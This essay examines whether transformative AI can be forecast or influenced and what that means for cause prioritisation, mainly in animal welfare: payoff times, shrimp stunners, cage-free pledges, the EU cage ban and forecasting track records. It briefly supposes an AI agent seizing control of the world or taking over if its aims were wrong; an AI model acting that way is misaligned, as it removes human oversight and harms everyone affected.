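# Whether transformative AI can be influenced, and what that means for choosing between causes

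## What it means to predict, influence or adapt to transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy, politics and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects rather than by how it works or how capable it is. By contrast, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can do, and superintelligence is AI that far outdoes people at nearly all such tasks. A system less general than AGI might still be transformative, for example if it doubled the speed of scientific research, and an AGI that was too expensive to run would change very little.

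The prospect of transformative AI is relevant to people who have never worked on AI. Anyone who wants to do good with limited money has to practise some form of cause prioritisation, which means comparing problems, and ways of working on them, by how much good extra effort would do. Another million dollars can do little good even on an enormous problem if plenty of others already work on it or nobody knows how to reduce it. This comparison is central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful causes by evidence and argument. Its members work mainly on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

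Much charitable work assumes a stable world. A charity that persuades food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens expects that the companies and the hens will still be there when the pledges fall due. If AI might change that, the charity needs to know whether it can predict AI's effects, whether it can influence them, and how much to adapt its own plans. Animal advocates did much of the arguing about this in 2025 and 2026, but malaria charities and school funders face the same questions.

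The transition is the period in which transformative AI changes the world so much that today's assumptions stop holding. Lizka and West (2025) call it a "paradigm shift" in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, a set of research notes from a two-day sprint. It separates a "normal(ish)" era, similar to today's world with some adjustments, from a "transformed" era that would look alien to anyone alive now. For example, they imagine a powerful AI agent seizing control of the world, after which the corporate pledges and laws that animal advocates had won would no longer have any effect. They expect the change to be gradual, with the world becoming stranger and harder to predict the further ahead one looks, so "before" and "after" are labels of convenience.

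AI may become transformative gradually, so planning is easier with some markers along the way. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests a few: AI could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, or it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be seriously disrupted.

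Payoff time, the delay between spending effort and getting the benefit, is therefore important. Ord puts it at about five years for a book, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for readers to act on it. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025) gives three to five years for many corporate animal welfare campaigns, and mentions a project that helps shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter as a faster alternative. Whether five years is too long depends on when the transition comes.

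### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI now speeds up its own development. The most direct evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and had inside access to Anthropic, one of the leading developers, for the study. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Anthropic makes progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times), and AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By then, as they define the term, a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human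 researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Other forecasts are much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050 and a one in four chance of arriving by 2039. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

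These forecasts differ partly because they are about different things. To count as AGI in the survey, an AI has to outperform strong professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of their labour, and a majority of the panel has to agree that it exists. A superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research, and the economy could take some time to transform after it arrives. Experts in the same survey also forecast how important AI will be by 2040, which is closer to the definition of transformative AI. They gave a 35% chance that it will rank with agriculture or higher, and a 35% chance that it will rank with electricity.

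The sources' dates partly explain the rest. The survey and Ord's essay both came before METR's November report, as did an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, in which Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. METR had privileged access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate. Still, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, were among the slowest. The spring survey shows the same pattern. Its median expert expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete, four times in five, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had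 already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The early dates therefore deserve more weight than they did a year ago, though the late ones remain possible.

The 2025 writings on animals and AI rest on older evidence. Harris cited models that could complete tasks that take a person an hour about half the time, and polls whose dates for a 25% chance of AGI ranged from 2026 to 2032. Given that evidence, the claim that transformative AI might arrive by 2030 needed a defence. It needs less defence now, which strengthens arguments that start from an early transition but doesn't support their later steps.

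### Prediction, influence and adaptation

Discussions of what to do about AI often fail to distinguish between predicting it, influencing it and adapting to it. Predicting the course of AI means knowing enough about it to plan on it. Influencing AI means changing its course, or its effect on a cause, in a direction one can tell is good. Adapting means changing one's own plans because of AI, without trying to change AI. Everyday cases show that it is possible to predict or influence something without being able to do both.

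| | People can influence it | Nobody can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | A houseplant, which lives with water and dies without it | A solar eclipse, which astronomers can time to the minute |
| Not predictable | A close election, which no poll can call but campaigning can shift | The weather on a wedding day a year from now |

Strictly speaking, everyone affects the weather. The atmosphere is so sensitive to small disturbances that driving to work today probably alters next year's rain. But this is not influence in the sense above, because no driver can tell whether the change is for better or worse.

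The election also shows that people can influence something without being able to predict how it will end. A campaigner doesn't need to know who will win, only which candidate a leaflet will help, and a few more votes might matter most when nobody can call the race. "Nobody can predict AI" is therefore ambiguous. People can still influence AI if the claim means that nobody knows how AI will turn out, but not if it means that nobody knows what a given effort would do to AI. Harris does not separate these two meanings in the case for quick results, which starts from the idea that advocates either cannot predict AI's course or can predict it but not influence it.

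Adaptation is possible in every cell of the table. People buy dark glasses for an eclipse, and a couple can decide to hire a tent for their wedding without a forecast for the day if they know it often rains that month. In *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, Häberli (2025) treated adaptation as a position in its own right. Häberli described effective altruists as split between people who worked on AI safety (preventing AI from doing serious harm) because they expected transformative AI, and people who worked on other causes as if it were not coming. Häberli asked the second group to assume that it probably is coming and to plan accordingly, without any duty to move into AI safety.

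One reader of Häberli's post gave AI tutoring as an example, saying that at least two evaluations in African countries had found very large effects, which a funder of schools might want to take into account. Another objected that a tutoring chatbot is quite different from a machine that remakes the economy, though both are called AI. That seems right, and both can be reasons to adapt. A funder can compare tutoring software with textbooks and teachers in the usual way. Transformative AI is harder to adapt to because it might change what schooling is for.

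The alternative to adapting is business as usual, which means keeping the strategy one would have had without expecting transformative AI. Outsiders can't always easily tell which a group is doing. Harris warns that a group running corporate campaigns might be focusing on fast results or might simply be carrying on as before, and the difference is whether it has checked that its campaigns will produce results in time. Ord says in the July interview that one of the standard mistakes about AI timing is to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

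### Four senses of "influence"

The claim that nobody can influence AI could mean several things, and it may be true in one sense and false in another.

The claim that nobody can influence transformative AI could refer to humanity as a whole or to any single actor. Humanity has some influence, since people build AI and could build it more slowly. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Ord considers a treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence possible. Forecasts of arrival dates often deliberately exclude this kind of influence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, gives dates on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out anything governments might do to slow it. Even if collective choices decide everything, a charity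 with a dozen staff could, much like a single voter in a national election, have a counterfactual impact close to zero, meaning that almost the same things would have happened without its action.

Someone who can't influence AI itself may still be able to influence how it affects a particular cause. Changing AI itself would mean, for instance, persuading a developer to add concern for animals to the written principles that it trains a model on. Lizka and West doubt that such changes would carry over to later and much stronger systems, whose developers may train them in other ways. Harris instead gives the example of cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without raising or killing an animal. AI might make this meat cheaper than ordinary meat within a few years, but animals may not benefit if lobbying by farming companies has led to a ban by then, or if a health scandal has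 put people off trying it. An advocate who prevents the ban changes how AI affects animals without having to influence its developers. The advocate does have to predict that AI will bring the price down, but that is a far narrower prediction than a forecast of AI's whole course.

The size of an effect is also distinct from its direction. *How I'm thinking about the next 3 years*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats direction as by far the biggest obstacle to work aimed at the period after the transition. The stakes in that period are so large that reliably good work would almost certainly beat anything aimed at the years before, but it is hard to know whether a given effort would do good. Lizka and West think the effects of most such efforts could about as easily be negative. Harris suggests, for example, that training chatbots to side with animals too insistently might turn the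 public against the whole idea. A person can thus have a great deal of power over an outcome and no influence, if they cannot tell whether an action's total effects are better or worse than those of the alternative. Philosophers call this inability cluelessness.

The last distinction is between effects before and after the transition to transformative AI. Suppose McDonald's has promised to buy only cage-free eggs. Lizka and West see no particular reason to think it would keep the promise once human labour had lost its economic value. By then McDonald's might not exist, and perhaps eggs and cages would not either. The promise would still benefit the hens it keeps out of cages before then. An advocate who claims that an effect will continue after the transition needs a reason to expect it to last. That reason is usually a lock-in, an event that fixes some feature of the world for a very long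 time. For example, the US Department of Agriculture is instructed to buy surplus farm products. Lizka and West worry that more rules like this, perhaps enforced by AI, could keep factory farms running after people had stopped eating what they produce. Stopping such a rule now would influence the period after the transition. They had not found a concrete opportunity to do this, though they say they had not looked for long.

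### The "different ball game" assumption

Many arguments about AI and other causes are based only on what happens before transformative AI arrives. Suppose the risk of nuclear conflict is 0.5% a year. If transformative AI is 50 years away, the chance of a conflict before it arrives is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. If it is 15 years away, the chance is 1 − 0.995^15, or about 7%. An early transition therefore seems to make work on nuclear risk, or on any other problem that does its damage year by year, less important, because the problem has less time to matter.

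The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion also depends on the premise that the world after the transition will be so different that nobody can make useful plans for it today. Without that premise, a nuclear war after the transition would count too, and so would whatever today's work had done to prevent one. *The future will be weirder than that*, another forum post, supports the premise by arguing that even if AI stopped improving at the level of a very able human, nearly everyone would lose their job, and today's political, economic and social environment would very probably cease to exist.

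Work done today could matter through its effects before the transition to transformative AI, through its effects on how the transition goes, or through separate effects on the world afterwards. In a February 2021 comment addressed to Ajeya Cotra, Michael Aird, a researcher in the effective altruism community, objected that many people give the third kind of effect zero value without noticing that they are making an assumption. On that assumption, improving government decision-making would count for its effects up to the transition and for helping governments handle AI, but not for the better decisions they might make afterwards.

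The definition of transformative AI does not require this view. It compares AI to the industrial revolution, and countries, religions, ideologies and political systems that existed before the industrial revolution lasted long after it. Aird added that some people who pushed for democracy or the abolition of slavery had effects on the industrial world that were probably predictably good and did not come from changing how industrialisation happened. Knowing where it would happen would still have helped them, because they could have concentrated on the countries about to become powerful. Aird later thought the different ball game assumption was at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but nowhere near 99% likely to be almost entirely true, and wanted people's choice of causes to reflect that gap.

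Cotra answered that lock-in is the best reason to expect any effect to last for centuries, and that many people may expect the technology for it soon after transformative AI. One example would be space probes carrying instructions that correct their own errors. If lock-in follows quickly, few effects will last unless they work through the transition. Aird largely agreed, and wanted more effort to go into lock-ins before or around the transition than into anything else of this kind. But Aird thought people were treating "the most compelling reason" as "the only reason", and "a substantial chance" of early lock-in as a near certainty.

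The historical analogy is weaker than it looks. The organised British campaign against the slave trade dates from the 1780s, when the industrial revolution had already begun, so it is as much a case of acting during a transition as before one. The campaigns that people remember are also the ones that worked. And humans ran the institutions throughout industrialisation, but might not after transformative AI. Aird's more modest point, that the assumption is a matter of degree, survives these objections. Lizka and West come close to making the assumption in practice, since they advise advocates to count effects after the transition as roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to persist. Yet they also think that parts of US law are unusually likely to survive. The "different ball game" assumption is therefore a sensible starting presumption, though it allows exceptions if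 each is argued for separately.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until AI's effects are clearer could make it harder to influence. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology most easily while it is young, when they cannot yet foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, industries, laws and habits have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

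In terms of the table, a technology tends to start near the close election and move towards the eclipse. Ord describes the same dilemma for AI without using Collingridge's name. He thinks uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is unlikely to go away until it is upon us, and by then only the crudest responses will be left. He compares someone who treats this uncertainty as a reason to do nothing to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

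Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency, and influence over AI does not have to shrink steadily. Ord expects that if transformative AI does not arrive until 2035, unemployment may by then have reached double digits and the public may feel strongly about AI. Regulation that nobody could pass today might then become possible, and advocates who have no influence now might gain some. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that remain easy to correct, which means giving something up for option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

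### What "near-term" means

In the debate over causes, a near-term outcome is an effect that arrives before the transition. Writers on AI ethics use "near-term" differently, and not always consistently. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that these writers mix four dimensions: whether an issue arises from today's AI systems or much more advanced ones, whether its effects on society come soon or late, how certain and well understood it is, and how extreme the effects might be. This has led people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

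For choosing between causes, an outcome is near-term if it happens before the transition to transformative AI, whether or not it involves AI. A hen avoiding a cage in 2027 is a near-term outcome. An injustice that today's hiring software makes permanent is mostly not near-term, because most of it would occur after the transition. Which outcomes count also depends on when someone expects the transition. A benefit that arrives in 2032 is near-term for someone who expects it in 2038, but too late for someone who expects it in 2028.

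## The argument for concentrating on near-term outcomes

The argument for choosing work by its near-term outcomes has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Either people working on a cause cannot predict how AI will bear on it, or they can predict this but cannot change it.
2. Effects that people cannot predict or cannot bring about should carry no weight in their choice of work.
3. Work done now will have no predictable effects after the transition.
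4. Some work done now has predictably good effects before the transition.

Therefore, people working on the cause should choose between kinds of work by comparing their effects before the transition.

Premises 1 and 2 remove any reason to try to steer AI. Premise 3 covers work unrelated to AI, such as a law that protects hens. Under this premise, nobody can foresee what good the law might do after the transition, so by premise 2 that good doesn't count. Premise 4 ensures that there is still a choice to make. If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, because only effects before the transition still count. People dispute premise 1 on the evidence. They dispute premise 2 on principle, because a small chance of improving an enormous future might be worth more than a certain benefit today.

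### Where the argument comes from

Tristan Cook made an early version of this argument in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* (2022), a post for funders of global health and animal welfare. Cook distinguishes fast work, whose benefits come at once and then stop, from slow work, whose benefits continue for years. Pain relief medicine is fast, while better animal welfare laws and schooling that raises a child's later earnings are slow. Most of the work these funders rate highest is slow. Cook then supposes that AGI is one year away and that slow work will do nothing after it arrives. In that case a funder should spend everything on fast work, because the projects that do the most good over decades are unlikely to also do the most good in their first year.

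In one of Cook's examples, the best fast work does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow work, but only a quarter as much in the long run. If the slow work does 1 unit of good in its first year, the fast work does 5 units and stops, and the slow work eventually does 20. The fast work therefore does more good if the transition is a year away, and the slow work does more if there is no transition. If the slow work goes on producing 1 unit a year, it draws level after five years, so a funder with these options only needs to know whether the transition is more or less than five years away. Cook's numbers are illustrative, and real funders know theirs much less well.

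One reader replied that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder who thought AGI was just around the corner to respond by buying quick welfare improvements. The reader thought such a funder would surely want to prepare for AGI or influence it. The reader made an exception for people who believe nothing can be done about AGI, but found that belief shaky. Cook answered that the idea would become more palatable as AGI got closer. The two agree on the reasoning, since the reader's exception is roughly premise 1.

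Jamie Harris made a version of this argument in 2025 in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, which began as an impromptu talk. Harris makes a conditional claim, that advocates who accept premise 1 should try to reduce animal suffering "with high confidence on very short timeframes". Harris calls this a valid and plausible response to short timelines, but doesn't assert that premise 1 is true and lists other ways for advocates to change course. Karen Singleton replied that this is the wrong response to uncertainty, because the most important work during a transition might be the hardest to measure in the short term. Singleton's example was influencing the assumptions that people are now building into new economic and technical systems. But anyone who thinks they can do that predictably has already rejected premise 1, so this objection doesn't refute the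 conditional claim either.

Other people have reached a similar conclusion through cluelessness. Jesse Clifton ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent futures containing suffering on a vast scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), Clifton announced that the job no longer made sense, because Clifton had come to think that nobody can tell whether such work increases or reduces expected suffering. Clifton moved to part-time grantmaking for animal welfare. The group's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton was also not confident that animal welfare work escapes the same problem, and this doubt bears on premise 4. Giving a hen more space predictably benefits the hen, but it also affects prices, diets and land use, with long-term consequences that nobody can foresee.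 Calling the work good overall requires a rule, such as premise 2, that lets us set those effects aside.

### A normal era and a transformed one

Premise 3 comes from a review that Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West published in July 2025, a month before Harris's post. Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, had commissioned West to advise advocates on what transformative AI should mean for their work, and Vaintrob joined in her spare time. They planned to spend two days on the review and spent closer to three. Both mostly think about AI, neither was working in animal welfare, and they say their conclusions are tentative. The review does not cover how animal welfare compares with other causes if transformative AI is coming.

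The review distinguishes work aimed at the "normal(ish)" era from work aimed at the "transformed" era. Work aimed at the normal(ish) era has a better record but less time to pay off. The futures in which that era lasts longest may also be bad for other reasons. For instance, a large nuclear war might stall AI progress, but it would probably derail animal advocacy too. Work aimed at the transformed era might affect far more animals, but advocates would need reasons to think that it will still matter by then and that it will help. It might also be unnecessary, because a transformed world could treat animals well without prompting or have no animals in it. A few kinds of work, such as building skills and money that advocates can redirect later, might be useful in both eras.

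Lizka and West mainly advise counting effects after the transition as about zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. They expect little about the world to be the same by 2035. As a crude rule, they suggest ignoring any benefit that takes more than ten years to arrive, though a yearly obsolescence rate based on forecasts would be more accurate.

This is weaker than premise 3 because it sets a default that allows exceptions. They know of no strong way to produce predictable effects after the transition, but think some people should keep looking. They tentatively conclude that animal welfare does not yet need radical change, and they are unsure how much heavy discounting would alter its priorities.

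Lewis Bollard, who led farm animal welfare grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked why effects after the transition should count for almost nothing. In a comment on the review, Bollard described six outcomes for 2050 and considered whether McDonald's cage-free policy would still matter in each. It would not matter if there were no physical humans left, if food had changed completely, or if people no longer wanted McDonald's. It would still matter if McDonald's survived a radical change in the world, if AI turned out to be more like the internet, or if AGI never came. Bollard did not think the first three outcomes were obviously more likely than the last three.

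Premise 3 is only about what happens after a transition, and two of the outcomes in which the policy endures, the internet-like AI and the absence of AGI, contain no transition. They are reasons to doubt that one is coming. The real counterexample to the premise is a world that changes radically but still has McDonald's. West answered that companies already use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their pledges, and the upheaval of the global order would give them a better one. And if a McDonald's could run without people, somebody would probably soon find a more profitable way to produce eggs than battery cages, possibly a crueller one. West claimed only that nobody should assume a pledge will keep its value. Michael St Jules, another commenter, pointed out that people made rich by automation might happily pay for cage-free eggs anyway. A pledge could then survive the transition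 and be fully honoured without having any counterfactual impact.

West's presumption therefore looks right for corporate pledges. But Bollard's other cases still matter to the practical choice, because someone who thinks the world has a good chance of being fairly ordinary in 2040 should consider what a pledge would do then.

### What the argument recommends

The shrimp project that Harris recommends for its speed is the Humane Slaughter Initiative, run by the charity Shrimp Welfare Project. SeafoodSource's *UK nonprofit ensuring viability of shrimp welfare commitments through electrical stunner agreements* reports the charity's estimate that farmers raise more than 440 billion shrimp a year. Producers traditionally kill shrimp by putting them in ice slurry or leaving them to suffocate in the air, which can take many minutes and potentially hours. Electrical stunners make them unconscious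 before slaughter.

According to Shrimp Welfare Project's *Humane Slaughter Initiative*, the charity pays for the machine, and the producer pays for freight and import duties and agrees to stun at least 1,900 tonnes of shrimp a year. The buyer agrees to prioritize producers who stun. The charity keeps ownership, so it can take the machine back from a producer who breaks the terms. The manufacturer needs about six months from order to delivery, mostly to build the machine.

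In another comment on Lizka and West, Vasco Grilo calculated that the first benefit arrives about 19 months after a donation, allowing a year to reach a signed agreement and about seven more months to get a stunner working. Money given in December 2026 would therefore start to help shrimp in the middle of 2028. The programme is also growing. In September 2025 Shrimp Welfare Project announced its 21st agreement and put the total effect at about 4 billion shrimp a year (*Major milestone for humane slaughter*, 2025), and it has since signed a 30th. Installation lags behind signing, however, and in April 2025 fewer than 40% of the 17 stunners promised by then were in use.

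Even this example loses a good deal of its value under premise 3. Grilo assumed that a donation buys ten years of stunning. If nothing counts after five years, only 3.4 of those ten years remain, or 34% of the value. With a ten-year limit, 84% remains. Speed also decides how the groups rank. Most of the other groups working on invertebrates that Grilo recommended did research, which would probably take much longer to help an animal, and Grilo would no longer recommend them under either limit.

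The same reasoning favours changes at points where the supply chain is narrow. A few hatcheries and slaughterhouses serve many farms, so one new machine can affect a large number of animals as soon as it starts running. It also makes delay more attractive. If farming will be irrelevant in ten years and a new farm takes five years to build, holding up construction for five years does as much good as preventing it.

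Quick work may depend on earlier, slower work. All 11 of Britain's major supermarkets now have dated commitments on shrimp welfare, and Aldi Süd's deadline for stunning all the farmed shrimp it buys is 2035. SeafoodSource describes the free stunners as a way to fulfil these commitments, and many of the producers signed jointly with a European buyer. If every advocate had spent the past decade on quick results, the charity might have found fewer buyers willing to sign. The surer someone is of an early transition, the less this matters, because slow work done now is less likely to have time to produce results.

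### What the argument rules out

Harris says that the argument rules out speculative work on laws and institutions, whose effects are uncertain and might take years to appear. The campaign against cages in the European Union shows how long such work can take. According to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026), Compassion in World Farming launched the campaign in 2018, and nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed its petition. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and the campaigners sued. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had to give them a new timetable.

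The Commission expects to present rules for hens on 9 December 2026. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft that would give existing cage farms 12 years to convert. If the law takes effect in 2028, the last hens would leave their cages in 2040, 22 years after the campaign began. Anyone who had accepted the argument in 2018 and expected an AI transition in 2035 would have seen little reason to start the campaign.

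But payoff time is measured from the next hour of work, and this campaign's first eight years have already passed. Its supporters call the 12-year period "far too long". About 135 million hens in the EU were living in cages in 2025, so lobbying now for a shorter period could help many of them within a few years of the law taking effect. The draft also requires new and refurbished egg farms to be cage-free within one year and most hatcheries to stop killing male chicks within five. That practice affects around 330 million birds a year. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to starting a campaign like this one than to finishing it. A blanket ban on legislative work would also rule out court orders that stop some cruelty immediately.

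### Why it does not support business as usual

People who already work on animal welfare or global health might welcome the argument because it seems to let them carry on, but much of their work would produce results too late to qualify. Corporate campaigns are the clearest example, because they produce concrete results and many advocates think of them as quick. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that companies had met 92% of the cage-free egg pledges that fell due in 2024. But pledge deadlines are usually some years off, because farms need time to rebuild or refit their barns. On Harris's figure of three to five years, a campaign that began today would help its first hens between late 2029 and late 2031, which is too late for someone who expects the transition in 2029.

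A group can also pass the test without having applied it to its work. In the 2022 forum discussion *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, a person who worked on bednet distributions for the Against Malaria Foundation said that AGI timelines made no difference to their daily work. Nets protect people from the first night, so the work may well be fast enough.

Bednets also raise a problem for premise 3. A child saved by a net might live another 70 years. If the transition is five years away and nothing after it counts, the net gets credit for only five years of life, or 7% of the usual figure. That seems wrong, because a child who is alive when the transition comes will probably go on living unless the transition kills people. One reader of *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* suggested that if a superintelligence with good aims will soon arrive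 and can keep people alive, delaying a death until then might be worth more than saving a life normally would be, and cheap nets that last only a year might be good enough. Premise 3 is therefore much easier to defend for institutional gains such as a company's pledge, which the company must still honour after the transition, than for survival.

### The two halves of premise 1

Premise 1 covers two situations that support different conclusions. Suppose advocates cannot predict how AI will affect farming and, unlike campaigners in a close election, cannot tell what their own efforts would do either. They then have no idea whether a law passed today would still protect any hens after the transition, so premise 3 follows fairly directly. But they might learn more as the transition approaches, which is a reason to save some money rather than spend it all on quick results. And if they don't know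 when the transition will come, they cannot be sure which projects would produce results before it.

Now suppose that advocates can predict AI's effects but cannot change them. Premise 3 no longer follows, because they might predict that some of today's work will last. If they knew that AI would make cages unprofitable by 2035, a ban that took full effect in 2040 would achieve little, and they would do better to help hens sooner. If they knew instead that egg farms, and the courts that enforce rules on them, would be much the same after the transition, the ban would keep most of its value. They should make opposite choices in these two cases, even though they cannot influence AI in either. Being unable to influence AI is therefore a reason to focus on near-term outcomes only if they also expect present work to stop mattering. Otherwise, it is a reason to plan around what AI will do.

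### How much time the argument needs

The argument also depends on how soon the transition comes. If it comes before the middle of 2028, money given now for a new shrimp stunner will probably help no shrimp. Only very fast work, such as Cook's example of pain relief, could still help. Many organisations have nothing like that to offer, so premise 4 would be false for them. If the transition comes in 2050, even the slow European cage ban would have a decade of full effect, and the argument would change few decisions. The argument makes the most difference if the transition is between about two and fifteen years away. That range includes a large share of current forecasts, though the shortest leave almost no time.

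The quick work must also have room for more funding. The Shrimp Welfare Project currently funds one stunner per producer, reconsiders only after a year of successful use, and needs producers large enough to meet its minimum volume. If many donors accepted the argument at once, they would use up the best opportunities of this kind, and those left might be weaker than opportunities outside their own cause. The premises give no reason to favour animals over people, so a donor who counts only effects before the transition ought to compare shrimp stunners with pain relief for patients, or with anything else that works fast.

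### Harris's doubt

Harris is less optimistic about focusing on quick results than about any other listed response except carrying on as before. The shift might even do harm, because it would make factory farming less likely to end before the transition. Harris thinks that for the very long run, ending factory farming matters far more than reducing suffering over the next few years. Working to end it is riskier, since transformative AI might arrive first and the effort might fail. Harris still thinks focusing on quick results is the most reasonable choice for people who are fairly confident of an early transition and pessimistic about forecasting or influencing what follows.

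This doubt amounts to rejecting premise 3, which assumes that a world that enters the transition without factory farms will predictably treat animals better afterwards. That may be true if earlier attitudes or laws carry over. But Lizka and West expect some new technology to displace farmed animals, much as tractors displaced oxen, whether or not advocates have won by then. This suggests that ending factory farming before the transition matters less than Harris supposes. They also mention that improving animals' lives as much as possible now might be the best way to improve them later, in which case the two goals would not conflict.

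The doubt also depends on the transition coming fairly late. A campaign that may not end the use of cages on European farms until 2040 is very unlikely to end factory farming worldwide by 2032, so an advocate who expects the transition in 2032 would give up little by switching to work with quick results. An advocate who expects it in 2050 could lose a real chance of abolition by switching.

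## How far the course of AI can be forecast and changed

Premise 1 is that people working on a cause either cannot predict how AI will affect it, or can predict the effect but cannot change it. There is now some evidence on both points. Researchers have compared forecasts about world politics and AI with what happened, and others have tried, with mixed success, to change AI systems, AI companies and the laws that govern them.

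### Forecasts over 25 years

Long-range forecasting is hard to study because a proper experiment takes as long as the period being forecast. Open Philanthropy notes in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be, and how much should we rely on them?* that most of the debate rests on anecdotes. People who think such forecasting is possible list a few old predictions that came true, and those who think it is impossible list a few that failed.

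*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) could do better because it used forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected decades earlier. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people which of about 20 countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which countries' borders would change. By 2022, all the forecasts could be checked.

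The study measures accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. On borders, the specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), but both groups beat a formula that always gave the true frequency of border changes, even though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. Forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, and the errors grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

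This is real but limited evidence that some people can predict some things 25 years ahead. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, all answering in a hurry, and only three countries on the nuclear list changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose things that change slowly, since nobody could expect to name the American president 25 years ahead.

The study also tested how much its results depended on how history happened to go. The nuclear specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. An AI transition would be at least as large a shock. The study therefore gives advocates some encouragement in forecasting which countries will still allow cages in 2040 if the world stays recognisable, but much less help in forecasting what farming will look like after a transition.

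### AI forecasts compared with events

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of these were about AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

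The same forecasters were far too optimistic about green technology, so forecasters don't always underestimate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of everybody's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula that extended the trend.

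The tournament also found that people who forecast the near future well did not tend to agree about the distant future. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so a charity can't settle on a long-range view of AI by copying the people with the best short-range record.

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who forecast 2025, most of them fairly junior people with some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so this was an unusual crowd. Some of its median forecasts were very close:

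| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
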